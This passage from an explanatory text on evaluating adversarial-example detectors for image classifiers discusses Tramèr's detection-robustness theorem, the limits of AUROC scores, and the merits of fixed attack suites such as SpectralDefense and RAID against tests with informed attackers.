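He acknowledges that his argument has a gap. An impractically slow classifier might be easier to make robust than a practical one, which would make the implied accuracies less surprising. He replies that a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but does much worse on new ones.

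Results from methods with mathematically guaranteed accuracy fit the theorem well. One such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

#### Why an AUROC of 0.99 is not suspicious in itself

The theorem does not apply to the usual AUROC scores, because the second case of the proof needs the detector to handle any image x′ within ε of x. An AUROC for PGD covers only the images that PGD produces, and x′ may not be one of them. A detector could rank PGD images perfectly while accepting many other misclassified images nearby. Tramèr left out detectors with only a single AUROC score, because that score does not usefully limit worst-case error.

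On CIFAR-10, at a 1% false positive rate, Perturbation Forgery missed at most 2.4% of the images from any of the nine attacks. If the classifier's own error rate is about 5%, which is typical for this type of network, Tramèr's formula gives a robust accuracy of at least 91.6% at 4/255. The theorem would turn this into a classifier with the same accuracy at 2/255, where the best classifier in his 2022 comparison reached 85%. The detection rates are believable as averages for nine attacks, but if they held for all attacks within the budget, they would imply a better classifier than any in that comparison.

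The white-box results are less surprising. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.9092 gives an error rate of about 17% for both natural and adversarial images at the best single threshold. The formula then gives a robust accuracy of about 60%, well below 85%. This estimate could be close to the truth, or a stronger attack could lower it.

The theorem does not cover make-up, stickers and other attacks without a pixel budget. Testers usually describe an adversarial patch by its size, and Tramèr points out that size does not satisfy the triangle inequality. So the theorem cannot show whether high scores on these attacks are plausible, even as worst-case claims.

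### The case for fixed suites

A fixed suite makes it possible to compare detectors because it can test them all on the same images. This also lets researchers use the more precise statistical tests for paired scores. Tests with informed attackers give each detector a different set of images, since an attack designed for one detector may be meaningless for another.

*SpectralDefense* (2021) presents a method for detecting attacks from an image's frequencies, along with an early attempt at such a suite. The suite is a public collection of attacked images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, made with the free program Foolbox. It includes only successful attacks on images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and pairs each attacked image with its original. A year later, Granese and colleagues wrote that detectors still had no equivalent of RobustBench, the standard benchmark for robust classifiers.

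Fixed suites also take less work, because testers create the images once and can reuse them for every new detector. If a suite had 1,000 images for each of 13 attacks, Perturbation Forgery would take about 11 minutes to score all 13,000, and EPS-AD about 14 hours. A company could repeat the test after every software update to check that its detector had not become worse. A test with informed attackers takes more work because someone has to design the attacks for each detector and check that they are strong enough.

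A bad result on a fixed suite is more conclusive than a good one. EPS-AD fails on Diff-PGD, which is enough to show, without testing an informed attacker, that the detector cannot be relied on against every attack. Running a fixed suite first can therefore save the effort of designing special attacks for a detector that already fails on ordinary ones.

Fixed suites are most relevant when attackers reuse public tools. Wang and colleagues made their gradient-based attacks with Torchattacks, a free software library, and their generative attacks with the original developers' code. Someone with modest skills could run the same programs with the same settings. If that person does not know a detector is present, or has only one attempt, average detection of known attacks is a reasonable guide to the risk. Detecting known attacks is a narrower claim than robustness, but it may matter most for some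 systems.

Stored images are also limited because they were made to mislead particular models. *RAID* (2025) provides a public test set for detectors of AI-generated pictures. In its experiments, images made to mislead one of seven detectors mainly worked on others with a similar architecture. Some detectors built on convolutional networks were barely affected by images made against other types, with AUROC scores of at least 0.93. A detector with an unusual design could therefore do well on a stored set because none of the images were made to mislead a similar detector.
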